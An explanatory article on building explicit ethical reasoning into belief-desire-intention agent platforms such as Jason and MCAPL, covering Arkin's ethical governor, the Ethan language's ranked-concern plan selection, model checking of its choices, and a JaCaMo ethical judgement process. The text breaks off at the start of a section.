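# Implementing Machine Ethics Reasoning in Agent Platforms

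## How agent platforms choose actions and where ethical rules can enter

Machine ethics studies how to build machines whose decisions take account of right and wrong. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and its publications range from essays to working prototypes. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched the literature and found 48 machines that had been implemented or described in enough detail for others to implement.

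An agent platform is software that runs programs called agents, carries messages between them and connects them to an environment, which may be a simulation, a house fitted with sensors or a robot's body. Many platforms also supply a fixed procedure that each agent follows to choose its next action. This procedure is useful for machine ethics because a programmer can choose the exact step at which an ethical rule, such as keeping someone's medical details private, takes effect.

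Such agents predate those built around large language models and work differently. A programmer writes the possible courses of action in advance, as short symbolic rules, and an interpreter picks among them. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, survey attempts to combine the two approaches. They warn that developers of learned agents increasingly ignore notions such as belief and intention, and that this harms the engineering.

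### Beliefs, goals and plans

The usual design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which computer scientists took from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are states of affairs for the agent to bring about, and they may conflict with each other. Intentions are the desires the agent has committed to, and they must be consistent with each other. Despite the psychological terms, the implementation is simple. A belief is a logical fact in a database, such as `happy(bob)`, and an intention is a stack of partly completed plans.

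BDI agents seldom work out plans from scratch. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) explains that automatic planning takes so much computation that many researchers doubted its usefulness under tight time limits and turned to plans that a programmer prepares beforehand. The Procedural Reasoning System of 1987 used such prepared plans. Anand Rao's 1996 language AgentSpeak reduced the approach to a small logical notation, and the Jason platform runs an extended version of the language.

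Take a home-care agent that stores an elderly resident's health readings and can pass them to other people. In Jason one of its plans might be:

```
+!share(Reading, Person) : available(Person) <- .send(Person, tell, Reading).
```

The line means that when the agent acquires the goal of sharing a Reading with a Person, and believes that this Person is available, it can pursue the goal by sending the Person a message containing the Reading. The part before the colon is the trigger, which here is the arrival of a new goal. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context condition, and the part after the arrow is the body, a sequence of actions and further goals. Capitalized words are variables, so the same plan works for any reading and any person.

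### The reasoning cycle

The interpreter runs the same loop again and again. Without its bookkeeping, the AgentSpeak version that Vieira and colleagues formalise goes like this:

1. The agent takes in messages and percepts and updates its beliefs. Each change of belief becomes an event, and so does each new goal.
2. The interpreter selects one event.
3. It retrieves the relevant plans, meaning those whose trigger matches the event.
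4. It keeps the applicable ones, whose context conditions follow from the agent's current beliefs.
5. It selects one applicable plan and adds it to the intentions. A plan for a subgoal goes on top of the stack that produced the subgoal; an event from outside starts a new stack.
6. It selects one intention, executes the next step of it and clears away whatever has finished.

If *ps* is the plan library, *te* the triggering event and *bs* the set of beliefs, steps 3 and 4 amount to two filters (leaving out the substitution of values for variables):

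```
RelPlans(ps, te) = { p in ps : the trigger of p matches te }
AppPlans(bs, R)  = { p in R  : the context of p follows from bs }
```

The agent's programmer can define the function that makes each selection at steps 2, 5 and 6. By default, Jason takes the first plan whose context holds, so the order of plans in a file determines which is preferred, even if the programmer did not intend a preference. When no plan is applicable, Jason generates a failure event, which other plans can handle.

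The interpreter tests a plan's context condition when it selects the plan, but not again while the body runs. This matters when the plan carries an ethical rule, because the situation can change before the body finishes. A Jason agent performs only one action per cycle (*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability*, 2016), so the body can take many cycles. For example, a plan to read out a resident's blood pressure may pass its test while the resident is alone and reach the speaking step after a neighbour has walked in.

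Negation in a context condition also needs care, because `not p` holds whenever `p` does not follow from the agent's beliefs. The agent may believe `p` is false, or it may have no information about `p`. A rule that allows disclosure when the resident has "not objected" therefore allows it even when nobody has asked the resident.

Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, identify another weakness in the plan model. A plan library is usually a flat collection, although the right way to pursue a subgoal can depend on the larger goal it serves. For example, the one-line plan above does not distinguish between sharing a reading during an emergency call and sharing it in small talk. They propose letting a plan contain its own subplans and reactions, which apply only while the agent pursues that plan's goal, and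 have implemented this in extended versions of Jason and of ASTRA, another AgentSpeak platform.

### What the main platforms supply

Jason is written in Java, and a developer can change parts of its reasoning cycle without rewriting the rest. In *Stream-based perception for cognitive agents in mobile ecosystems* (2024), for example, a subclass of Jason's `Agent` class overrides the event-selection method to send incoming percepts through a separate event-processing engine, while still using Jason's deliberation and belief base.

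JaCaMo combines Jason with two other systems. *Multi-agent Oriented Programming with JaCaMo* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2013) describes using Jason to program the agents, CArtAgO to program the environment they share and Moise to program the organisation they belong to. A CArtAgO environment is made of artifacts, objects such as a calendar that agents can observe and operate. A Moise organisation specifies roles, shared goals and the duties that come with a role.

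SPADE is a Python platform whose agents exchange messages over XMPP, an instant-messaging protocol. A basic SPADE agent consists of a connection, a message dispatcher and a set of behaviours that receive the messages. BDI requires the SPADE-BDI plugin, whose *Creating Plans in AgentSpeak* describes plans with a trigger, context and actions, as in Jason. Other plugins add artifacts and norms, which are rules about what agents must, may or must not do.

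Developers who have to verify their agents can use MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages). It contains a toolkit for writing BDI interpreters and a model checker, which checks whether a stated property holds in every run of a program. Its main agent language is Gwendolen, which Dennis and Farwer developed to test the toolkit and its connection to the model checker (*Gwendolen*). The distribution also includes a variant called Ethical Gwendolen and a ready-made ethical governor.

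### Implicit and explicit ethics

A cash machine checks the account before it pays out, but it has no representation of honesty. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor calls such a machine an implicit ethical agent, because its designers built the ethical considerations into its construction. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, interprets them for the case at hand, and can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, an agent is explicit if one can find normative premises directly in its program or its reasoning. Moor's other two kinds are things whose actions merely have ethical effects, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans.

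By that test, two care agents that send exactly the same messages can be classified differently. If the first has only one plan for sharing readings, and that plan names the district nurse as the recipient, it protects privacy implicitly. The second is explicitly ethical if its program includes a rule that disclosure without consent violates privacy, and its interpreter checks that rule before selecting a plan.

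Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), prefer implicit agents to explicit reasoning wherever they suffice, because designers can evaluate the moral choices while they build the machine and can give assurances about it. Industrial robots could always injure people, but they worked in spaces that only trained staff could enter, whereas assistive devices in a home have no such enclosure. Dennis and Slavkovik see explicit reasoning as the only option where the setting is too complex or unpredictable for the designer to settle each case beforehand. To these settings, Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, adds agents that learn and open systems that other agents may join or leave, which will meet events that no check before deployment could have covered.

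*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) gives the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. People may smoke in their own homes, but society also spends a good deal on making sure they know the risks. The robot might therefore confirm that the owner knows the dangers and not interfere after that. What it should do depends on whether the owner already knows them, which the designer could not tell it in advance.

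None of this makes the machine answerable for what it does. Moor accepts that a robot can be causally responsible for a harm, in which case he would repair or reprogram it. Dennis and Slavkovik reserve categorical morality for people and speak only of degrees of morality in machines. The roboticist Alan Winfield sees a "huge gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the word "agent" for the systems in their survey because philosophers dispute what agency requires.

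The principles can come from theory or from examples. In a top-down design, the programmer chooses a moral theory or code of conduct and gives the agent the means to apply it. BDI platforms suit this approach because their plans are already rules. In a bottom-up design, the agent learns to judge new cases from examples of good and bad choices. Hybrid designs combine the two. GenEth, a system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, has elements of both, since it learns a readable principle from the judgements of professional ethicists. Each option gets a score on features such as privacy and patient safety, and inequalities over the differences between scores determine which of two options to prefer. For example, the principle might favour an action that is much worse for privacy because the alternative is slightly worse for the patient's safety. GenEth can show the inequality it used, which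 many learned systems cannot do.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Dennis and Fisher report that Ronald Arkin's robotics group at Georgia Tech is generally credited with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning, an "ethical governor" for armed robots built in 2009. The name alludes to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe bounds. Arkin's governor sat between the software that chose the robot's behaviour and the controllers that moved its parts, and it intervened only when a proposed action was lethal.

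It began by collecting evidence. A module turned sensor readings, target information and mission data into logical assertions, for instance that a target was close to a medical facility. An interpreter then compared the assertions with the active constraints, which were either prohibitions or obligations. One prohibition, from the laws of war, read `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`. The decision had this form:

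```
permit(action)  if and only if  no active prohibition is true
                           and  at least one active obligation is true
```

The robot therefore held fire when a prohibition applied or when nothing in its rules of engagement called for force. If the governor vetoed an attack, the robot continued its mission, and its planning software received a report of which constraints had failed so that the software or a human commander could look for another course of action. If the governor permitted an attack, it still searched for the combination of weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage.

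People remained responsible here too. The procedure ran only when lethal force was authorised and a person had already assumed responsibility for it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) designed a "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission and examined what follows if operators can override the system.

Reasoning with the constraints was probably easier than obtaining the facts they refer to. Arkin's group assumed that the robot could accurately tell combatants from civilians, and Dennis and Fisher note that the case studies supplied such information up front. The tests therefore provide little evidence of whether a robot in the field could obtain it. Dennis and Slavkovik find the same assumption throughout the machine ethics literature, though it is seldom stated so openly. They also object that the governor's reasoning was ad hoc,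 with no formal logical theory to guarantee that its deductions were correct.

A veto also cannot supply a better action. Arkin told Robohub that he meant the architecture to generalise beyond weapons, and a later version for healthcare does more than veto. It monitors conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease, who may have lost the facial expressions that others rely on. Its rules select a spoken intervention or a gesture in response to cues such as raised voices.

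### Six places for a rule

Dennis's 2021 talk *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* defines an ethical reasoner as a function. It takes a situation, an "ethical encoding" (such as a set of rules or a table of utilities) and the available actions, and returns the subset of those actions that it recommends or allows. Arkin's veto fits this definition. An agent platform has six natural places for such a function, and they differ mostly in how much of the situation and how many of the alternative actions the function receives.

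A plan's context condition is the easiest place to add an ethical rule, since it requires no change to the platform and can use any of the agent's beliefs. But it only gives a yes or no about one plan at a time, so it cannot rank one bad option as less bad than another.

The plan selector, at step 5 of the cycle, receives all the applicable plans together and can rank them. This is useful when every plan breaks some rule, and the Ethan system uses it to choose the plan that breaks the least serious rules. The developer has to modify the interpreter, and the selector needs information about which rules each plan would break. It can also choose only among plans that the programmer has written.

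A developer can instead add whole stages of deliberation to the cycle. In Costantini's design, the agent suspends its current work from time to time and inspects its own behaviour. The designer specifies a pattern of past events that triggers a check, a property that should then hold over a time interval, and optionally a repair, which may even replace a component of the agent. These checks take time away from the agent's task, and the designer can set how often they run.

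An agent can also leave ethical judgement to separate agents that it consults by message. Dennis and Fisher argue for an arbiter that draws on several evidential reasoners, each assessing one consideration, because different considerations need different kinds of evidence. A simulation can predict a collision, but it is unlikely to reveal much about privacy among a family and its health workers. A diagram in Dennis's talk shows separate reasoners for politeness, dignity, privacy and safety. AgentSpeak suits this arrangement because one intention can wait for a reply while the others continue. The programmer must handle replies that arrive late or not at all.

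Ethical rules can enter in a layer between the agent and its actuators, as they did in Arkin's governor. Every action passes through this layer, whichever plan it came from, and the software underneath need not be a BDI agent. But the layer receives only the action, without the goal behind it. The logician Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues, whose work Dennis and Slavkovik survey, want ethics built in deeper, at the level of the operating system. Their example is a robot guarding a prisoner of war who attacks it. One module handles self-defence and another the care of detainees, and Bringsjord's group argues that only the architecture that contains both can detect the conflict between them in advance.

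Finally, a rule can sit outside the agents, in the environment or the organisation. A CArtAgO artifact can refuse an operation, and a Moise organisation can issue obligations that agents take into account. The Moise project also lists a separate normative programming language among its related tools. Unlike a rule inside a single agent, a rule in the environment binds agents that its author did not write. But it covers only what passes through the environment, so agents can bypass it by messaging each other directly.

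### One privacy rule in two places

Suppose that the home-care agent must not pass the resident's health readings to anyone without the resident's consent. With the rule in context conditions, the sharing plan becomes two:

```
+!share(Reading, Person)
   : available(Person) & consent(Person)[source(resident)]
   <- .send(Person, tell, Reading).

+!share(Reading, Person)
   : not consent(Person)[source(resident)]
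   <- !ask_consent(Person).
```

The words in square brackets restrict the test to beliefs that came from the resident's own agent. Without them, a nephew's agent could defeat the rule by sending a "tell" message containing `consent(nephew)`, because Jason by default adds the content of any such message to the receiver's beliefs. Jason's tutorial describes the same flaw in an agent that trusts anyone it believes to be sincere, and fixes it in the same way. The second plan applies when consent is missing. Without it, the goal would fail because the agent would have no applicable plan.

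The programmer now has to find every other plan that sends a reading, such as the weekly summary plan, and add the condition there too. If a colleague writes a new plan next year and forgets the condition, that plan will send readings without checking for consent, and the platform will raise no error. But each plan can have its own version of the rule, so an emergency plan can send the ambulance crew a reading without consent. Tools that work on plans can also read the rule. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a simulated household robot in Jason that explains unexpected actions by collecting the context conditions of its current intention. A care agent with that mechanism would list consent among its reasons.

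With the rule in a layer before the actuators, the original one-line plan stays as it was. The programmer writes a single check, in Java, in the class through which the agent's actions and messages leave Jason. In outline it is:

```
forbid send(Person, Content)  if  health(Content) and not consent(Person)
```

This covers all present and future plans, but the layer has to classify every message, whereas the sharing plan handled only readings. A numerical reading is easy to recognise, unlike a remark such as "She had a bad night", which may disclose more. The layer also needs a trustworthy record of consent, either from the agent's beliefs or from its own store.

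The layer must also report a refusal to the agent. If the layer silently drops the message, the plan finishes as though the nephew had received it. The layer should instead make the action fail, and the programmer should add a plan that handles the failed goal, with the trigger `-!share(Reading, Person)`, by asking the resident for consent. Unlike the context condition, the layer catches cases where the resident withdraws consent after the interpreter has selected the plan but before the message is sent.

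## Ethan: choosing the plan that breaks the least serious rules

A consent test in a plan's context condition and a check in front of the actuators both return only yes or no. Neither can choose between actions when every available one breaks some rule, as when an aircraft's brakes fail and each route off the runway would damage something or hurt someone. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) introduced the agent language Ethan for such cases. Ethan is a modified version of Gwendolen, the main language of the MCAPL toolkit, and its interpreter picks the plan that breaks the least serious rules.

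The project grew out of the problem of certifying unmanned aircraft. Researchers had already used formal verification to check that an aircraft's control software obeys the Rules of the Air, roughly a highway code for pilots. But people also expect a human pilot to act ethically, and to disregard those rules if someone's life depends on it. Ethan lets a designer write such expectations in a form that a model checker can test.

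### Changes to the interpreter

Ethan leaves normal flight alone. Its designers assume that the programmer's regular plans are ethical and that an earlier verification has shown them to comply with the Rules of the Air. The trouble starts when no plan applies, or when the agent has tried a plan and it does not seem to be working. They made four changes to Gwendolen to deal with this:

- The agent holds an ethical policy. This is a list of ethical concerns, such as not colliding with people, each with a rank for its gravity and a guard stating the context in which it counts.
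- The interpreter records each plan it uses for a goal, together with the values of the plan's variables. It does not use a plan again for the same goal, even if the plan's context condition still holds.
- If no untried plan is left, the interpreter asks an external planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns it risks breaking.
- The plan selector compares the applicable plans under the policy and takes the most ethical.

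The record of tried plans stops the agent from repeating a plan that hasn't worked. Suppose an intruder approaches the aircraft head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, and all the agent's regular plans obey them. If the intruder is still approaching after the turn, the condition for turning right still holds, so without the record the agent would turn right again. Ethan rules out that plan because the agent has already tried it, so the agent calls the planner.

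Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in planner for each test scenario, with the routes and labels already in it, rather than building a general planner.

The planner receives the agent's goal and the list of relevant concerns, but not their ranks. The designers could have sent it the whole policy and let it return the single best plan. They kept the policy private because revealing it can be undesirable in some cases, though they don't describe one. For example, the planner might belong to another company that wants the aircraft to take a particular route. If that company knew the ranks, it could work out how to label the plans so that the agent would choose that route. Privacy is weak protection against this, since a dishonest company could have its planner mislabel plans anyway and could infer the ranks from the agent's choices. A stronger reason to rank the plans inside the agent is that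 the choice then stays in the program that the model checker examines.

### From general concerns to ranked ones

An agent cannot test a route against "do not harm people" until it knows what would harm people in its current situation. Moral philosophers call a general concern like this "formal", and it becomes "substantive" once the context determines what would violate it. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air.

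Ethan's contexts are flight phases, and the aircraft is in exactly one of them at a time. An entry `E(c, φ, i)` in the policy means that in context *c* the outcome φ breaches a concern of rank *i*, where 1 is the least serious. For an aircraft lining up on a runway, the policy amounts to this:

```
E(lineup, damage to own aircraft,            1)
E(lineup, collision with airport hardware,   2)
E(lineup, collision with a person,           3)
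E(lineup, collision with a manned aircraft,  4)
```

When the aircraft is avoiding an intruder, the list of concerns changes and includes the Rules of the Air. Breaking either the turn-right rule or the 500-foot rule on low flying has rank 2, hitting objects on the ground has rank 3, and hitting another aircraft has rank 4. The agent can therefore break the Rules of the Air to avoid a collision.

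The designer translates general concerns into concrete ones by hand, and Ethan does not check the translation. In the 2013 paper's general ordering, harm to people is the most serious breach, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. Yet the line-up policy treats damage to the aircraft as less serious than damage to airport hardware, which reverses the last two. There may be a good reason for this, since a broken runway light could endanger other flights, but the concrete policy is supposed to refine the general one, and with this reversal it no longer does.

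### Comparing two plans

To compare two plans, the selector starts at the gravest rank and works downwards. The first rank at which the plans break different numbers of concerns decides the matter:

```
n(r, p) = number of concerns of rank r that plan p breaks

p is more ethical than q  if and only if  n(r, p) < n(r, q)
    at the highest rank r for which n(r, p) and n(r, q) differ
```

If two plans have the same numbers at every rank, they are equally ethical. A plan that breaks no principles is better than any plan that does. The 2016 version of the work ensures this by adding to every policy an empty principle that is always satisfied. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates the policy used in that version.

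Under this order, no number of less serious breaches outweighs a more serious one. For example, a plan that breaks ten concerns of rank 3 is preferable to a plan that breaks one concern of rank 4.

This is an interpretation of the 2013 definition, whose printed text cannot be right. As printed, one plan is better than another if the second plan breaks a concern graver than every concern in its own set of broken concerns. This is impossible, because that set includes the concern itself. The definition works if it uses the first plan's set instead. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a 2023 talk, Dennis gives a slightly different rule: ignoring the concerns that both plans break, the better plan is the one whose worst broken concern is less serious, or, if these are equally bad, the one that breaks fewer concerns overall.

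The two rules agree on all the published examples but can select different plans, so anyone who reimplements Ethan has to choose between them. Suppose plan A breaks one concern of rank 4 and one of rank 2, while plan B breaks a different concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1. Counting down the ranks selects B, because B breaks nothing at rank 2. The rule in the talk selects A, because A breaks two concerns and B breaks three.

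### The brake failure

Dennis and colleagues developed their test scenarios in discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off while a manned aircraft crosses the runway ahead. The runway has lights along both edges, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right.

In normal operation the agent polls the vehicle's sensors, asks for a regular route if all is well, and follows it. A belief rule defines "all is well" as the absence of any belief that the brakes have failed. Once the agent learns of the failure, the rule stops holding, and the plans that depend on it no longer apply. The interpreter has nothing left to try and calls the planner, which returns three plans:

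| Route | Rank 4 | Rank 3 | Rank 2 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | none | none | airport hardware | own aircraft |
| Turn right | none | person | none | own aircraft |
| Straight on | manned aircraft | none | none | none |

Ethan first rejects going straight on. That route breaks only one concern, but the concern is at rank 4, while the other routes each break two concerns at lower ranks. Ethan then rejects turning right because it breaks more rank 3 concerns than turning left. The aircraft therefore turns left, through the runway lights.

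The result depends on the order of the ranks. One code listing in the 2013 paper reverses the ranks of the same four concerns, giving damage to the agent's own aircraft rank 4 and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 1. The reversal looks like a slip, because the listing for the intruder scenario follows the order in the paper's prose. But an agent using the reversed ranks would treat going straight on as violating only the least serious concern, and would roll into the manned aircraft.

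In the intruder scenario, the agent has to make more than one ethical choice. After the right turn fails, the planner offers three plans: a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2); an emergency landing, which breaks the 500-foot rule (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) and the other aircraft (4); and a return to base, which risks only hitting the other aircraft (4). The agent turns left. The intruder matches the turn, so the agent rules out that plan and returns to base.

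In a third scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. It can land in a field crossed by power lines, in a field with people in it, or on an empty public road. The agent rules out the field with people because landing there would break a rank 5 rule. The other two options both break a rank 4 rule by risking damage to critical infrastructure, but the field with power lines also breaks a rank 3 rule because the aircraft might hit objects on the ground. The agent therefore chooses the road.

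### How the model checker explores an agent program

A model checker covers every possible run of a program, whereas testing covers only the inputs a tester chooses. To model-check agents, early researchers translated programs in a restricted form of AgentSpeak into the input language of SPIN, an existing model checker, according to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024). MCAPL checks the agent program itself, which removes the risk of a translation error.

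Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe how. The agent's program runs in an interpreter written in Java. The interpreter in turn runs on Java PathFinder, a special version of the Java virtual machine that can save the state of a running program and return to it. In outline, the search goes like this:

1. Run the agent until its next step could go more than one way, for instance because a percept may or may not arrive.
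2. Save the state and follow one of the possibilities.
3. When that run ends or reaches a state already explored, return to a saved state and follow a possibility not yet tried.
4. Stop when none remain, or when some run violates the property under test.

The person doing the verification also has to decide what the agent might perceive. They work out from the program which percepts it can react to and have the checker try every combination, instead of modelling the weather, the sensors and the other traffic. In a simple example from Dennis's talk, a vehicle stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is a path. The checker tries both percepts together, each alone, and neither. With *n* such percepts there are 2^*n* combinations, so the search grows quickly and is typically much slower than checking a separate, simplified model.

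Properties combine operators for time, such as "always" and "eventually", with operators for what an agent believes, intends or does. For a rescue robot, one could require that if it believes it has found a trapped person, then eventually it either believes that the person is free or intends to free them. A conventional safety property would say that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with one about the agent:

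```
always  not bad              (about the world)
always  B_agent (not bad)    (about what the agent believes)
```

They state that the resulting guarantees cover the system's decisions but not its effects on the world. Claims about those effects require further assumptions about the sensors and the control system, which the method aims to keep explicit.

### What the checks established

MCAPL's property language had no operator for ethics, so Dennis and colleagues made Ethan store ordinary beliefs about which plans applied, which the agent had tried, and which concerns its current plan broke. They admit this is undesirable, because beliefs added only for verification can affect how the program runs.

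For the intruder scenario they then proved four properties, one per concern. The first and last were, in plainer notation:

```
always ( B concern(turn_right_rule)
         -> B others_violate([turn_right_rule, 500_feet_rule, objects, aircraft]) )

always ( B concern(aircraft)
         -> B others_violate([aircraft]) )
```

Here `concern(X)` means that the selected plan breaks X, and `others_violate(L)` means that every untried plan breaks at least one concern in the list L. So the second formula means that the agent risks hitting the other aircraft only if all its untried plans risk that too. The intruder could appear or disappear at any point and each plan could succeed or fail, so the checker went through all the orders in which the agent might try the plans. Each proof explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer with a 3.06 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory.

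The four formulas alone do not guarantee that the agent follows the plan order. Suppose the left turn has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing without trying the return to base. This is the wrong choice, because the landing breaks two further concerns. But every formula still holds, because the return to base also risks hitting the other aircraft, and that risk appears in all four lists. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option.

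The follow-up article, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), reports that the agent provably picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". According to Dennis and Slavkovik, the team replaced the planner with a component that produced plans with arbitrary labels, and the checker went through all combinations of labels. In every case, the agent took a plan only if the others had worse labels. This tests the selector without relying on any particular scenario.

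This check does not test the ranking. An agent with the reversed numbers from the misprinted listing would pass, because it would follow its policy faithfully. The team checked the ranking separately, using an emergency landing with four possible sites. They kept the concerns that each site would break the same and let the checker vary which sites were available. The aircraft landed on a public road only if there was no empty field. If the ranking had been reversed, the checker would have found a run in which the aircraft chose the field full of people over the road.

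The 2013 paper describes its verification as preliminary, and how far the method scales was then an open question. Ethan is still used as an example. Dennis and Fisher's 2023 book devotes a chapter to it, and the MCAPL distribution includes the low-fuel scenario among its Ethical Gwendolen programs.

### What the proof takes on trust

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) points out that Ethan relies on external entities to identify which concerns an action affects. Suppose that the planner in the brake-failure case overlooks the member of staff. Turning right then carries only the label for damage to the aircraft, at rank 1, so Ethan prefers it to turning left, which also has a label at rank 2, and the aircraft heads for the person. Every property that the team proved still holds, because the agent believed it was taking the best route. Missing labels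 are particularly dangerous because they always make a plan look better than it is.

The labels also record only that a plan risks breaking a concern, not how likely the breach is or how bad it would be. A field with one person in it gets the same label as a field with a hundred. If the left turn is unavailable, turning right will almost certainly hit the member of staff, and the manned aircraft has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to clear the runway in time, the agent still turns right because rank 3 is less serious than rank 4.

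In their 2018 paper, Dennis and Fisher left open how far such labels should include severity and uncertainty, and in a 2023 talk Dennis still listed the treatment of risk as a question for future work. Adding probabilities would be a substantial change. Under strict ranks, even a minute chance of a rank 4 breach outweighs the certainty of a rank 3 breach. To avoid this, the designer would have to specify numerically how the risks compare, and part of the appeal of a ranking is that nobody has to do that.

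The designer must also know all the flight phases in advance, and the phases must not overlap. If the aircraft could be in two phases at once, one policy might rank φ2 above φ1 and the other φ3 above φ1, leaving no ranking between φ2 and φ3. For unknown contexts, Dennis and colleagues suggest a separate agent that represents the context and tells the aircraft what would breach each general concern there. They did not build this agent, though later systems do switch rule sets as the context changes.

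### Whether a machine may break its rules

Ethan treats ethical rules as soft constraints, which an agent may break if the alternatives are worse. Matteo Turilli, whose argument Dennis and colleagues discuss, held that a machine's ethical rules have to be hard constraints, which block an action before it happens. He reasoned that people can disregard a norm but the threat of punishment gives them a reason not to, whereas a machine doesn't respond to that threat. Arkin's governor for armed robots uses hard constraints of this kind.

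A veto works for Arkin's robot because the robot can always hold fire. The aircraft without brakes has no equivalent option, because all three of its routes break a concern. A governor that blocked all three would leave it rolling towards the manned aircraft, which is the worst outcome in its policy. Charisi and colleagues argue more generally that absolute rules are unlikely to be viable for machines or people.

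However, Ethan's policy cannot mark a concern as absolute, so the agent will violate even the highest-ranked concern if every available plan does. A regulator could understand and test a rule that the aircraft never steers at a person, but Ethan guarantees only that it does so when every other plan on its list is at least as bad. This guarantee is weak when the list is short. If the planner returns only one plan, the agent will carry it out, however terrible it is.

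Dennis and Slavkovik trace Ethan's approach to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and not injuring others, and that no absolute theory covers them all. Ross held that people must judge which duty prevails in each particular case. Ethan's designer instead ranks the duties beforehand, once for each flight phase. This makes the policy checkable, but the agent cannot detect when an unusual case deserves a different ranking.

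Logicians have a related concept, the contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after an agent has neglected some other duty. For example, one should not break a neighbour's window, but anyone who does should pay for it. Ethan's concerns, by contrast, all apply from the start, so the agent can compare them before it acts.

The better choice seems to depend on whether the machine can do nothing without causing harm. The home-care agent usually can. If it refuses to send a blood-pressure reading to the nephew, he can ask the resident, and in such cases a plain prohibition is simpler and easier to check. But if the resident has collapsed and the only person within reach is a neighbour without consent to see the readings, refusing would harm the resident, so the agent needs some way to rank privacy against safety.

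## Trading agents with separate moral rules and ethical principles in JaCaMo

In Ethan, one ranked list determines both which outcomes are bad and which of them the agent should accept when it cannot avoid them all. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a separate set of rules for each, so that a designer can change one set without changing the other. An agent can use their "ethical judgement process" to choose its own actions and to judge those of others, whereas Ethan's selector only compares the agent's own plans.

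They first tried the process on a toy Robin Hood example written in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the conclusions consistent with a set of rules. They then built agents that use the process to trade shares on a simulated market in JaCaMo.

### From beliefs to right actions

The process considers single actions instead of whole plans, which its designers describe as a simplification. It has four stages:

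1. Awareness: the agent updates its beliefs and desires from the state of the world.
2. Evaluation: the agent works out which actions are possible and which are desirable. An action is possible if its conditions hold according to the agent's beliefs. It is desirable if the agent wants either the action itself or one of its consequences.
3. Goodness: the agent works out which actions are moral, using its values and moral rules.
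4. Rightness: the agent tests the actions against several ethical principles, and an order of preference over the principles determines which actions are right.

An action can be moral even if the agent cannot perform it or does not want to. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI*, give the example of saving the world.

The goodness stage relies on two kinds of statement. A value support links an action in a given situation to a value that the action promotes. A moral rule attaches a verdict, such as moral, amoral or immoral, to an action or a value in a given situation. In slightly simplified notation:

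```
value support:  < <action, situation>, value >
                < <give(a), {poor(a)}>, generosity >

moral rule:     < situation, <action, value>, verdict >
                < {human(a)}, <kill(a), _>, immoral >
                < {liar(a)},  <_, honesty>, quite good >
```

Under these rules, where an underscore stands for anything, giving to a poor agent is generous, killing a human is immoral whatever value it might serve, and any honest act towards a liar is quite good. Rules about values suit virtue ethics, while those about particular actions suit a code of duties.

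Value supports originally had to specify each action they covered. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique*, extended them to consequences, so a designer can state that any action that lifts an agent out of poverty promotes generosity, without having to think of every way to be generous.

An ethical principle is a function that returns true or false for an action. Three of the principles in the Robin Hood program are:

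```
perfAct(x):  x is possible, desirable and moral
dutNR(x):    x is possible and moral
desNR(x):    x is possible and desirable
```

All three also reject an action that is immoral or undesirable in any respect. This condition is necessary because an action can be moral under one rule and immoral under another, and the agent can have desires both for and against it.

Robin prefers `perfAct` to `dutNR` and `dutNR` to `desNR`. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. His moral rules approve of generosity to the poor, and Paul is the only poor agent he knows of. Of his eleven possible actions, four satisfy at least one of the three principles:

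| Action | perfAct | dutNR | desNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | no | yes | no |
| Steal from Prince John | no | no | yes |
| Steal from Peter | no | no | yes |
| Court Marian | no | no | yes |

No action is perfect, so the agent falls back on `dutNR` and gives to Paul. If the designer swapped `dutNR` and `desNR`, both thefts and the courtship would become right, and the gift would no longer be right. Robin would still consider the same actions moral.

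### Why the good is separate from the right

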